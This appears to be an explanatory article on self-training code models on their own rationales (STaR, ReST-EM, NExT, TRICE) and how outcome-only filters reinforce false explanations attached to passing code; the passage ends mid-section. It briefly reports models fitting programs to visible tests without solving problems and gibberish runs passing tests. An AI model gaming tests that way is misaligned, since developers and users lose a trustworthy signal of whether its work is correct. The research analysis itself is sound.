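# Self-training code models on their own explanations, and how it can reinforce wrong reasoning

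## What rationales and self-training are, and why code suits them

Self-training means fine-tuning a language model on text produced by the model itself or an earlier version of it. Developers of code models apply it to explanations as well as programs. The model writes its reasoning in plain language along with code, an automatic check decides which samples to keep, and the developers train the model on those samples. They often repeat this process several times. The method came from research on board games and school mathematics, and by 2026 it was routine in training models to reason and program. It needs very few human-written explanations. Its weakness is that the check usually runs the code and ignores the explanation.

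### The terms, on one small function

The Python function below should return the largest number in a list, and it has a bug.

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

It works on `[2, 7, 5]` but returns 0 for `[-3, -5]`. Changing `best = 0` to `best = xs[0]`, the first element of the list, fixes it.

A **unit test** runs a piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The buggy function fails this test and the repaired one passes:

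`assert largest([-3, -5]) == -3`

A **rationale** is the natural-language reasoning that a model writes before or alongside its code or answer. It can be as short as a comment:

`# best starts at 0, so a list of negative numbers returns 0`

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The **sampling temperature** T controls how varied the draws are. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). When T is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts look alike. Raising T makes the attempts more varied but also leads to more mistakes.

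`fix = model.sample(prompt, temperature=0.7)`

The usual score for code models, **pass@k**, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. For a single problem:

`solved = any(passes(program) for program in samples[:k])`

Measuring pass@k this way is noisy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead drew a larger number n of samples, counted the c that passed, and estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten samples of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. The best temperature depends on k. For one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred has to pass.

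**Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, adjusting its weights so that those examples become more probable:

`new_model = finetune(base_model, kept)`

An **outcome filter** decides what goes into that set. It keeps a sample if the final code or answer is correct, without looking at the rationale:

`kept = [(rationale, code) for rationale, code in samples if passes(code)]`

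The rationale goes into `kept`, but the condition after `if` mentions only the code.

### The loop in STaR

In 2022, developers who wanted a model to reason in writing could pay people to write thousands of rationales, or they could put a few examples in the prompt and accept lower accuracy. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, had the model write the rationales instead. Their method needs a large set of questions with known answers and a small set of worked examples, about ten. One round goes like this:

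1. Put the worked examples in front of each question, so that the model copies their form and writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key and discard the sample if the two differ.
3. Fine-tune the original model on the questions, rationales and answers that remain.
4. Go back to the first step with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

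Behind the second step lies an assumption that Zelikman and colleagues stated openly: rationales that lead to right answers are better than rationales that lead to wrong ones. They also showed that the loop approximates a standard method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, which moves the model's weights in the direction

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ]

Here x is the question, y is the right answer, and r̂ and ŷ are the rationale and answer the model wrote. The factor 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise, so whether a sample counts depends only on its answer. The other factor makes the whole sample more probable, including r̂.

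On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 36.6% with rationale examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without rationales. The loop above raised its score to 68.8%. Adding a step that shows the model the right answer raised it to 72.5%, level with a model thirty times larger. The rationales seem to have improved too. On questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after the training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale above the earlier one.

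But some bad rationales passed the filter. In one example from the appendix to *STaR*, the question is where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel has run to its home. The model's answer, "tree", is correct, but the reason it gives is that squirrels are not small dogs. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, whatever the reasoning. This was less of a problem in arithmetic, because a mistake in the written working nearly always produced a wrong sum, so the filter removed both.

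Even that protection weakened when Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 to collect more data. Right answers with wrong reasoning became more common, the written arithmetic steps became nonsensical, and the resulting models were worse. The researchers conceded that the method trains on undesirable rationales whenever they happen to reach the right answer, and left the problem open.

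### From expert iteration to rejection sampling

Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed using the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their system combines an apprentice, a neural network that proposes moves immediately, with an expert, a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The network trains to imitate the search, the search then uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine, and both get stronger. Starting with no knowledge of the game, the system beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer Olympiad champion.

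STaR keeps the alternation but replaces the expert with an answer key. Unlike the search in Hex, which gives the network better moves to copy and improves each round, the answer key is fixed and contains no reasoning to copy. It can only be used to reject rationales, so every rationale in the training set is one the model could already write.

This family of methods is called rejection sampling, after the statistical technique of drawing many candidates and discarding those that fail a condition. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single-round version that samples up to 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, keeps the correct ones, and drops any that repeat the same equations. The number of distinct solutions mattered more for accuracy than the total number of samples.

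*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) brought the loop to programming problems at scale with a method called ReST-EM. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between weighting samples and refitting a model to them. When the reward is only right or wrong, this means discarding the wrong samples and fine-tuning on the rest. The training problems were 2,342 introductory ones from APPS, a collection of coding exercises with tests. In each round, a PaLM 2 model wrote 64 programs per problem at temperature 0.7. Programs that passed the tests went into the training set, with at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning started again from the base model.

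Accuracy on APPS rose by 5.6 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and by 6.4 for the largest. Training on the models' own programs beat training on human-written ones. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. A second round made the models worse on new problems even as their scores on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small set of problems. Further rounds still helped on mathematics, where there were about three times as many problems.

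A temperature of 0.7 had damaged STaR's models but did no such harm in the ReST-EM experiment, though the models and tasks differ too much to compare the results directly. The examples in the ReST-EM prompt were step-by-step solutions for mathematics but plain programs for APPS. The coding results are therefore evidence that self-training improves code, but they don't show what happens to explanations.

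Later developers combined rationales with self-training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), to build the training set for R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt from a checkpoint of its own model and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. The final set held 211,129 samples on code, averaging 7,436 tokens. One of them, for a class with three short methods, has a rationale several times as long as the program. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba followed the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo.

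The filter is also common for coding agents, which work on a software project over many steps. Developers discard the runs whose final patch fails the project's tests, which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls "a standard method for training LLM agents". The mathematics has hardly changed since 2022. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) still describes both STaR and ReST-EM as maximum-likelihood training on selected responses.

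### Why code attracts the method

A self-training loop depends on its verifier, the component that decides which samples are correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats the verifier as the bottleneck, since the loop fails once bad samples enter the training data. A trustworthy verifier is hard to find for essays or advice, but a computer can run a program's tests in moments without a human reader.

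Tests also work when a task has many correct solutions. Chen and colleagues found that a program's textual similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to whether it works, because programs that behave differently from the reference often resemble it more closely than programs that behave the same. They therefore wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and judged programs by running them. The main precaution when running such programs is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a harmful program can do no damage.

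Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. So for many problems, a model that usually fails still occasionally writes a correct program. Tests can identify these correct programs, and fine-tuning the model on them can make it more likely to write similar ones.

The limited supply of human text is another reason to train code models on their own output. *Towards Self-Improving Language Models for Code Generation* calls high-quality human-written code "a finite, or at least slow-growing, resource", and applies expert iteration to programming without using any. Explanations of code are scarcer still. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) searched the commit messages, issue reports, discussions and code comments around 63 changes from five well-known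 Java projects. They found the goal of the change for 61, but the reason for it for only 34, the alternatives that the developers had considered for nine, and evidence that the change worked for two. The study left out chat logs and mailing lists, which may contain some of the missing reasons. Labelling the material and writing reference summaries for the 63 changes took about 83 hours of human work, which gives an idea of how much work a training set of human rationales would take.

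### A right program with a wrong explanation

So tests are plentiful and explanations are rare, and the loop uses the first to manufacture the second. The difficulty is that the tests give a verdict on the program, while the model trains on the program and the explanation together. Suppose that a model has to repair `largest` and produces two samples. Both contain the correct fix, `best = xs[0]`. The first comes with this rationale:

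> `best` starts at 0. If every number in the list is negative, no `x` is greater than `best`, and the function returns 0. If `best` starts as the first element instead, it is always a number from the list.

The second has this one:

> The loop skips the first element of the list, so `largest([-3, -5])` never checks -3. Starting from `xs[0]` makes up for the skipped element.

The first rationale is sound because its steps are true and support the fix. The second is false because a Python `for` loop visits every element. The buggy function returns 7 for `[7, 2]`, which would be impossible if the loop skipped the 7. The two samples contain identical code, so no test of `largest` can distinguish them. An outcome filter keeps both, and fine-tuning then makes both rationales more probable, including the false claim about loops.

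That claim does no harm in `largest`, where looking at the first element twice changes nothing. But if a model wrote a function to add up a list and started the total at `xs[0]` to make up for a supposedly skipped element, the function would count that element twice and fail a test. Tests therefore catch a false claim about code only on tasks where relying on it changes the output.

*Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) points out that correct outputs in coding tasks can come from flawed reasoning, and that running the code cannot reveal it. In *NExT* (2024), Ni, Allamanis and colleagues trained a model on its own explanations of bugs. They note that their test filter does not directly consider the quality of a rationale.

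How much this matters depends on whether STaR's assumption holds for code. Let s be the share of sound rationales among all samples, a the pass rate of code that follows a sound rationale, and b the pass rate of code that follows an unsound one. Among the samples that the filter keeps, the share of sound rationales is

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose 30% of the rationales are sound, and code passes 80% of the time after a sound rationale and 20% of the time after an unsound one. One pass through the filter raises the share of sound rationales to 63%, but more than a third of the training set still consists of bad explanations attached to working code. If code passes equally often after either kind of rationale, the share stays at 30%, however many samples the developers draw.

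## How the training loop works, shown on program repair

The 30% in that calculation is close to what researchers have measured in a real model. When Ni and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-L to explain the bugs in short Python programs, only about 30% of its explanations were correct. Some described exceptions (errors that stop a program) that had never occurred. Asking for an explanation could also make the repairs worse. On HumanEvalFix-Plus, a set of 164 buggy programs with strict tests, six models repaired an average of 56.2% of the programs when they wrote only code and 48.4% when they had to explain the bug first, although two of the six did better with explanations.

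Ni and colleagues developed NExT (Naturalized Execution Tuning) to train models to explain bugs better. NExT applies STaR's loop to program repair. They also measured the quality of the explanations separately from that of the code, which most work on model reasoning at the time did not do.

### The problem and its execution trace

Each repair problem has four parts: a one-sentence instruction, a buggy program, the tests that the repaired program must pass, and an execution trace for each test. An execution trace is a record of the variable values after each line of a program as it runs. Ni and colleagues write the trace into the program as comments. One of their problems asks for the sum of the digits of a number. This is the buggy program, with simpler names and a shortened trace for the input 345:

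```python
def digit_sum(n):        # (0) n=345;
    total = 0            # (1) total=0;
    while n:
        total += n % 10  # (2) total=5; (4) total=9.5; ...
        n = n / 10       # (3) n=34.5; (5) n=3.45; ...; (655) n=0.0;
    return total         # (656) __return__=13.33333333333333;
```

The numbers in brackets give the order of execution. The expression `n % 10` is the remainder after division by ten, so the first pass through the loop correctly picks out the digit 5. The bug is in the next line, where Python's `/` keeps the fraction, so 345 becomes 34.5 instead of 34. The loop then runs 327 times, until the number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the function returns about 13.33 instead of 12. Replacing `/` with `//`, which drops the fraction, would fix the bug.

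To save space, each comment lists only the variables the line changed, and if the line runs many times, it gives only the first few values and the last. With this format, 95% of the problems fit into about 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% for an earlier format that wrote out every executed line.

The trace doesn't record whether an `if` condition was true, so the model has to infer this from the lines that ran next. The trace also ends where the program crashes. In one published example, the model addressed only the crash and missed a second mistake on the same line, an off-by-one index.

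The prompt calls the trace a "cheatsheet" and tells the model to "pretend you did all the reasoning about execution yourself". A rationale from NExT may therefore read as if the model had worked out the program's values on its own, although they came from the Python interpreter.

### One round after another

For training data, Ni and colleagues took programs that language models had written for MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, and kept the ones that failed their tests. They used at most 20 failed programs per exercise. This gave 10,047 repair problems for training and 1,468 for evaluation, with no exercise in both sets. They call the collection MBPP-R. The whole training procedure fits in a few lines:

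```python
hard = [p for p in problems if pass_at_1(base, p) <= 0.10]
model = base
for i in range(10):
    kept = []
    for p in hard:
        samples = model.sample(p, n=96 if i == 0 else 32, temperature=0.8)
        passing = [(rationale, fix) for rationale, fix in samples
                   if passes(fix, p.tests)]
        kept += pick(passing, at_most=3)
    model = finetune(base, kept)
```

The first line selects the problems that the base model repairs in at most 10% of its attempts, estimated from 32 samples each. About half of the problems qualify. This halves the amount of sampling and also affects what the model learns. When Ni and colleagues trained on easy problems too, pass@1 was slightly higher (52.1% against 49.3%), but pass@25 was lower (73.4% against 79.4%).

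In the first round, the prompt includes three worked examples with rationales that the researchers wrote by hand, the only human-written rationales in the procedure. The model generates 96 samples per problem in this round because it rarely succeeds on hard problems. If it repairs a program 2% of the time, 96 attempts have an 86% chance of at least one success, while 32 attempts have a 48% chance. From the second round on, the fine-tuned model produces the right format without examples, and the number of samples per problem drops to 32.

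Each sample is one piece of text with the program between two markers. A short script cuts out the program and runs it on the tests. At most three passing samples per problem go into the training set, for the same reason that ReST-EM limits them to ten.

The last line fine-tunes `base`, so every round restarts from the original model, as in STaR. Ni and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting to samples from early rounds, which may be of lower quality. Restarting also limits how errors can build up, because a false claim about Python that enters the training set in round one survives only if the fine-tuned model repeats it in new samples and the code in those samples passes.

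After ten rounds, the researchers kept the version with the highest pass@1 on the 1,468 evaluation problems. They reported their main results on the same problems, which makes those results a little too favourable. The MBPP-R prompt also includes the same tests that are used to grade the answer, so a model can write a program that fits those particular inputs without solving the problem. Ni and colleagues found such cases when they read samples.

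### Equal credit for every token

Ni and colleagues write the training objective for round i as

θᵢ₊₁ = argmax_θ E_{(r̂, ŷ) ∈ Bᵢ} [ P_θ(r̂, ŷ | x, ỹ, T, ε) ]

Here x is the instruction, ỹ the buggy program, T the tests and ε the trace. The model's rationale is r̂ and its repaired program is ŷ. Bᵢ is the set of samples kept in round i, and θ stands for the model's weights. The new weights are the ones that make the kept rationales and programs as probable as possible.

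In practice, fine-tuning maximizes the logarithm of this probability. Because the model writes one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. With c standing for the four parts of the problem,

log P_θ(r̂, ŷ | c) = Σₜ log p_θ(r̂ₜ | c, r̂₍<ₜ₎) + Σₜ log p_θ(ŷₜ | c, r̂, ŷ₍<ₜ₎)

The first sum runs over the rationale's tokens and the second over the program's, and every term has a weight of 1. Like the answer key in STaR, the tests determine only whether a sample enters Bᵢ. Once a sample is in Bᵢ, a token that no test has checked counts as much as a token in the working code. When the rationale is longer than the program, most of the terms come from the rationale.

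For the digit problem, for example, the trained model writes about 140 words of rationale and a seven-line function. The function correctly replaces `/` with `//`, but it also adds `n = int(n)`, which does nothing because the input is already an integer. It passes all three tests.

The rationale is right that the program returns a fraction. According to its walkthrough of the trace for 345, the program adds the first digit, 5, to get a sum of 5, and the number becomes 34.5. The program then adds the second digit, 4, to get 9.5. That sum matches the trace, but the explanation is false, because 5 plus 4 is 9. The program actually added 4.5, the remainder when 34.5 is divided by 10, and the extra 0.5 comes from the bug.

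Ni and colleagues point to a minor logical error in this rationale and report that such errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer. If the model wrote this sample during training, the filter would accept it, and the false sentence about the digit 4 would get the same weight as the correct `//`.

The filter can also discard correct explanations. In another problem, a function must insert a given string after every element of a list. The model correctly found that the buggy program left out the string after the last element, but its repair put the string before every element and failed the tests. During training, the filter would have thrown away this correct diagnosis because the repair failed.

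### What improved

NExT raised PaLM 2-L's pass@1 on MBPP-R from 23.2% to 49.3%, which was above GPT-3.5 (42.9%) and below GPT-4 (63.2%). All these models are long outdated, so the comparison between training methods now matters more than the scores.

To find out whether the explanations had improved too, raters compared rationales for 104 problems without knowing which model had written them. They judged how well each rationale explained the bug and how well it suggested a fix.

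| | Explains the bug: correct / partly / wrong | Suggests a fix: correct / partly / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 27 / 24 / 53 | 31 / 5 / 68 |
| PaLM 2-L after NExT | 48 / 24 / 32 | 42 / 6 / 56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 / 26 / 35 | 44 / 16 / 44 |

The number of wrong explanations fell from 53 to 32, although the filter never checked the explanations. This is good evidence for STaR's assumption that explanations leading to right answers are better on average. Still, after ten rounds, more than half of the explanations were at least partly wrong. The ratings also don't show how many wrong explanations came with working code, which we would need to know to estimate how much bad reasoning the filter lets into the training set.

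Ni and colleagues also measured the quality of the rationales automatically. They gave each rationale to two smaller PaLM 2 models and asked them to use it to repair the program. The models' success rate should rise with good rationales and fall with misleading ones. They repaired 22.5% of the programs with rationales from the original PaLM 2-L, 28.8% with rationales from the trained model, and 44.8% with rationales from GPT-4.

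This gain of 6.3 points is much smaller than PaLM 2-L's own gain of 26.1 points. Before training, the smaller models did almost as well with PaLM 2-L's rationales as PaLM 2-L did itself (22.5% against 23.2%), but afterwards they were about 20 points behind. Their result with GPT-4's rationales shows that they could use better explanations. So a large part of what PaLM 2-L learned seems to have gone into writing the code, without appearing in the explanations. The measure only tests whether a rationale is useful for the repair, and a useful rationale can still contain false statements.

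On HumanEvalFix-Plus, whose problems were not used in training, pass@1 rose from 32.2% to 42.5%, a gain of 10.3 points. The abstract of the April 2024 preprint by Ni and colleagues gives the gain as 14.3 points, while the abstract of the later conference version gives 10.3. The detailed results are the same in both versions, so the higher figure appears to be an error that the researchers corrected in the abstract but left in one sentence of the main text.

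### What the rationales contribute

To see which parts of the method mattered, Ni and colleagues repeated the training without the execution traces, without the rationales, and without either. The table gives pass@1 and pass@10 in percent. The first two rows show results for the untrained model, which had three worked examples in its prompt.

| | MBPP-R, pass@1 | MBPP-R, pass@10 | HumanEvalFix-Plus, pass@1 | HumanEvalFix-Plus, pass@10 |
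|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationales | 23.2 | 54.7 | 32.2 | 73.8 |
| Untrained, code only | 25.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 78.9 |
| NExT | 49.3 | 73.5 | 42.5 | 69.1 |
| NExT without traces | 44.1 | 68.5 | 38.1 | 65.3 |
| NExT without rationales | 51.1 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| NExT without either | 44.9 | 63.2 | 31.4 | 49.0 |

Removing the traces made the model worse on both sets of problems, although its scores on the training problems hardly changed. Without traces, NExT is essentially STaR applied to code. On HumanEvalFix-Plus, training this version raised the model's own pass@1 from 30.3% to 38.1%, but its rationales became no more useful to the smaller models (30.6% against 30.4%). On MBPP-R, which resembles the training data, the smaller models' score with its rationales did rise, from 14.8% to 23.9%.

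Surprisingly, the model trained on code alone, without rationales, scored about two points higher on pass@1 on both sets. The rationales helped only when the model had several attempts. With ten attempts, the model that wrote rationales was more than five points ahead on both sets, and with 25 it was more than seven ahead. This is probably because a model that writes a diagnosis before the repair tries different diagnoses in different samples, and these lead to different repairs. Training on code alone may make the model more likely to repeat one kind of repair.

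The rationales also helped when the model had no traces. On HumanEvalFix-Plus, the model that wrote rationales without traces scored 38.1%, compared with 31.4% for the model trained with neither. Explaining the program in words seems to make up for part of the missing information about how it runs.

The rationales don't have to be true to provide any of these benefits. A wrong diagnosis also adds variety, and only one of the ten attempts has to produce a working repair, which can happen by luck.

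The second row of the table makes the HumanEvalFix-Plus result look weaker than the abstract suggests. The untrained model scored 45.3% when it wrote only code, which is higher than any of the trained versions. The reported gain of 10.3 points is relative to the same untrained model writing rationales, which had lowered its score by 13 points. So on unfamiliar problems, NExT mostly recovered the points lost by writing rationales. With ten attempts, the trained model did worse than the untrained model with rationales. On MBPP-R, the trained model improved by any comparison, but those problems are of the same kind as the training problems.

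### The same filter in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use this filter on much more data, often with rationales from a different model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model that reached the gold-medal level of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. NVIDIA's researchers collected about 165,000 programming problems and had a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, write rationales and code. If a problem had tests, they kept only the rationales that ended in correct code. For problems without tests, they generally chose the longer rationales, assuming that these reflect more thorough analysis. The resulting data for competitive programming contains 1.9 million samples in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million in which the model can run Python while it reasons.

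This is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The student can learn the teacher's false explanations, but it doesn't write the data for a next round, so its own errors can't feed back into its training. For problems without tests, the length rule does not check whether the code or the reasoning is correct.

Teacher models are also common in agent training. *Marathoner* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks and trained a much smaller model on the 40,820 runs that passed every test.

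Other developers still filter the model's own output. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen team trained a 32-billion-parameter model to fix reported problems in real software projects. The model reasons in writing, runs commands, edits files and submits a patch. The training went through three main rounds:

1. Train the model with reinforcement learning, using tests that it cannot see as the main source of reward.
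2. Sample new runs from the improved model and keep the good ones, for example long runs that pass all the hidden tests without any errors in the use of tools.
3. Discard the runs from earlier rounds, go back to the original checkpoint and fine-tune it on the new ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects, the success rate after fine-tuning rose from 30% to 37% and then to 43%. Some of this improvement has little to do with reasoning. Without such runs in its training data, the model solved almost nothing because it made formatting errors. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the written reasoning became more accurate.

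Meta's team saw that rewarding results can reinforce bad text. Some runs contained gibberish but still passed the tests, and reinforcement learning then made gibberish more common. The team stopped this by rejecting every run that contained a rare token the model had considered very unlikely. For mathematics, they removed problems that the model could solve in all 32 attempts without reasoning, partly, they said, to avoid reinforcing wrong reasoning followed by a memorized answer. Ni and colleagues had dropped easy problems mainly for efficiency and a better repair rate, but the precaution against reinforcing wrong reasoning applies to code too.

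*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) applies self-training to agents that answer questions about the weather by running code. Before any fine-tuning, 31.7% of runs from a model with 4 billion parameters were acceptable, compared with 55.0% from one with 27 billion. The developers kept at most two runs per question for each model, preferring runs with fewer errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses the opposite length rule. Neither rule is based on the content of the reasoning.

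A few pipelines use a model as a judge. For *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 both wrote the runs and scored them by comparing its patches with human-written ones. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which concerns agents for the physical world, adds a model that rejects incoherent or repetitive reasoning.

The equal credit for every token has survived in many of these systems. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Yang and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to each question. Each answer i has a reward rᵢ, and every token in it gets the same credit:

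Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Unlike NExT, this method also learns from failed answers, whose tokens get negative credit. But a false sentence in a successful answer still gets the same credit as the working code next to it.

An example from *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) shows how much unchecked text can enter the training data this way. A model wrote 16 answers to a programming question, and four passed. One of the four solved the problem in 114 tokens. Another was 6,945 tokens long and contained a correct program followed by unrelated code about permissions on Android phones. The checker had run only the program.

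Developers can avoid this by giving some tokens a weight of zero, so that they stay in the context but the model is not trained to produce them. *OriGent* (2026), a hardware design project, kept only runs that passed the tests, then excluded turns with tool errors, no reasoning, or more than 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Slinko and colleagues exclude steps that a second model judges to be wrong.

On-policy distillation goes further and gives each token its own credit. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model then assigns a probability to each token of it. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, a token's credit is

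aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

with both probabilities depending on the text so far. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced one of its reinforcement learning stages entirely with on-policy distillation. This method can penalize a false sentence in a rationale even when the final program works, but only if the teacher considers that sentence less likely than the student does. Its teachers often come from reinforcement learning themselves: DeepSeek trained specialist models for different fields with fine-tuning and then with rewards.

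## Explanations written after seeing the answer

An outcome filter keeps nothing when every sample for a problem fails. More sampling helps only up to a point. If a model fixes a bug once in a thousand attempts, the 96 attempts per problem in NExT's first round give it a 9% chance of a repair. The hardest problems therefore rarely reach the training set, and the loop stalls. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues got around this with a step they call rationalization, in which they show the model the right answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it.

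### The answer hint in STaR

After the ordinary sampling in each round, the model gets a second try at the questions it answered wrongly:

1. Add the right answer to the prompt as a hint. In a multiple-choice question, the word "CORRECT" follows the right option.
2. Let the model write a rationale and an answer in the usual style.
3. Discard the sample if the answer is still wrong.
4. Delete the hint, and add the question, rationale and answer to the training set.

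After the last step, the training example no longer shows that the model had a hint. The table compares the loop with and without hints on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. All figures are percentages.

| | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, training questions used | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 10.1 | 10.7 |
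| GSM8K, training questions used | 25.0 | 30.3 |

The gain on GSM8K is weak evidence that the hints help. Only 1.2% of the training questions were added using a hint, and the version with hints trained for 12 more rounds.

Hints made the clearest difference when the model added long numbers. With hints, it learned several lengths at once instead of having to master one before making progress on the next, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after a single round. But the hints also weakened the filter, because the model was more likely to reach the right sum despite mistakes in its written working when it was given that sum.

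### Which rationales a hint produces

Without a hint, the model draws a rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question. If the filter keeps only rationales that lead to the right answer y, the kept ones follow the distribution

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · 1(r leads to y) / p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the model's chance of answering correctly. This distribution is called the posterior. The filter removes the failures, but among the successes, a rationale that was ten times as likely as another remains ten times as likely. Each success takes 1/p(y | x) samples on average.

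A hint replaces this with a different distribution, q(r | x, y), over what the model writes when the answer is in its prompt. Sampling from q takes little compute because nearly all samples end in y. But q can give high probability to rationales that the model would almost never write from the question alone, which is all it has at test time.

Suppose that, without a hint, a model derives the answer to a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and reaches it through an empty justification once in 100,000. The filter then keeps a hundred derivations for every justification. If the model is shown the answer first, a justification is easier to write than a derivation, so it might produce five justifications for every derivation. Since both pass the filter, most of the training set would then be justifications.

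Statisticians would correct this by weighting each hinted sample by p(r | x) / q(r | x, y). Phan, Hoffman and colleagues tried a method of this kind in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) and ran into two problems. The weight is a product with one factor per token, and most factors are below 1, so short rationales got the highest weights and the model's rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. Careful tuning could prevent that, but then the model that wrote the hinted rationales learned to reason as if it had no hint, reach a wrong answer, and insert the right one at the end.

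They therefore developed a method called TRICE, which treats the rationale as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the data don't contain. The goal is to make the right answer likely, averaged over all rationales the model might write:

log p(y | x) = log Σᵣ p(r | x) · 1(r leads to y)

The gradient of this expression is the average of ∇ log p(r | x) over the posterior, so training needs samples from the posterior and not from q. TRICE approximates them as follows:

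1. Store one hinted rationale for each question.
2. At each training step, have the model write a new rationale from the question alone.
3. If the new rationale leads to the right answer, replace the stored one with it.
4. Train on the stored rationale, provided that it leads to the right answer.

Hinted rationales are thus used only until the model solves a question by itself. The logarithm also gives hard questions more influence than they have in STaR, which approximately maximizes p(y | x) itself. The gradient of p(y | x) contains an extra factor of p(y | x), so a question the model solves 1% of the time counts a fiftieth as much as one it solves half the time.

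With a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, TRICE scored 72.8% on a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, compared with 62.0% for STaR. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but plain rejection sampling without hints scored higher than both, at 77.9%. Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate whether the reasoning improved. Their correction also helps least with questions the model never solves alone, where it is most needed, because the hinted rationales for those questions stay in the training data to the end.

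*In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) takes a more favourable view of answer-conditioned reasoning. It assumes that correct, logical rationales are the ones a model would write if it already knew the answer, and trains the model to imitate, without seeing the answer, what it writes when given the answer. This assumption is reasonable for the posterior but much less safe for q, the text that a model writes with the answer in its prompt.

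### An off-by-one bug with a known patch

The function below should return the largest sum of k neighbouring numbers in a list.

```python
def max_group(xs, k):
    best = sum(xs[:k])
    for i in range(1, len(xs) - k):
        best = max(best, sum(xs[i:i+k]))
    return best
```

For `[1, 2, 9]` and k = 2 it returns 3 instead of 11. The known patch changes the end of the range to `len(xs) - k + 1`. A model that sees the patch might explain it like this:

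> The loop's upper bound is off by one. `range` excludes its end value, so the bound needs to be `len(xs) - k + 1` to include the last group.

This explanation fits the patch, and its statement about `range` is true, but that statement doesn't justify the `+ 1`, because `range` leaves out its end value in correct loops too. A model that applied the same argument to `for i in range(len(xs))` would add 1 there too, and a loop that reads `xs[i]` would then run past the end of the list and crash. The explanation's first sentence, that the bound is off by one, comes from the patch, not from the program.

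An explanation that could have led to the patch has to work out where the last group starts:

> The last group of k numbers starts at index `len(xs) - k`. For `[1, 2, 9]` and k = 2, that is index 1, but `range(1, 1)` is empty, so the loop never checks `[2, 9]`. The range has to end one past the last start, at `len(xs) - k + 1`.

As with `largest`, tests can't separate the two explanations. An outcome filter normally gives a little protection because code fails more often after an unsound rationale. The hint removes that protection. When the model can copy the patch, code passes almost every time after either kind of rationale, so filtering leaves the share of sound ones unchanged.

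### The cost in a controlled experiment

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on two sets of rationales that the model wrote for the same problems. The prompt for the first set contained only the problem, while the prompt for the second also contained the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only correct samples, used only problems with a correct sample from both prompts, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

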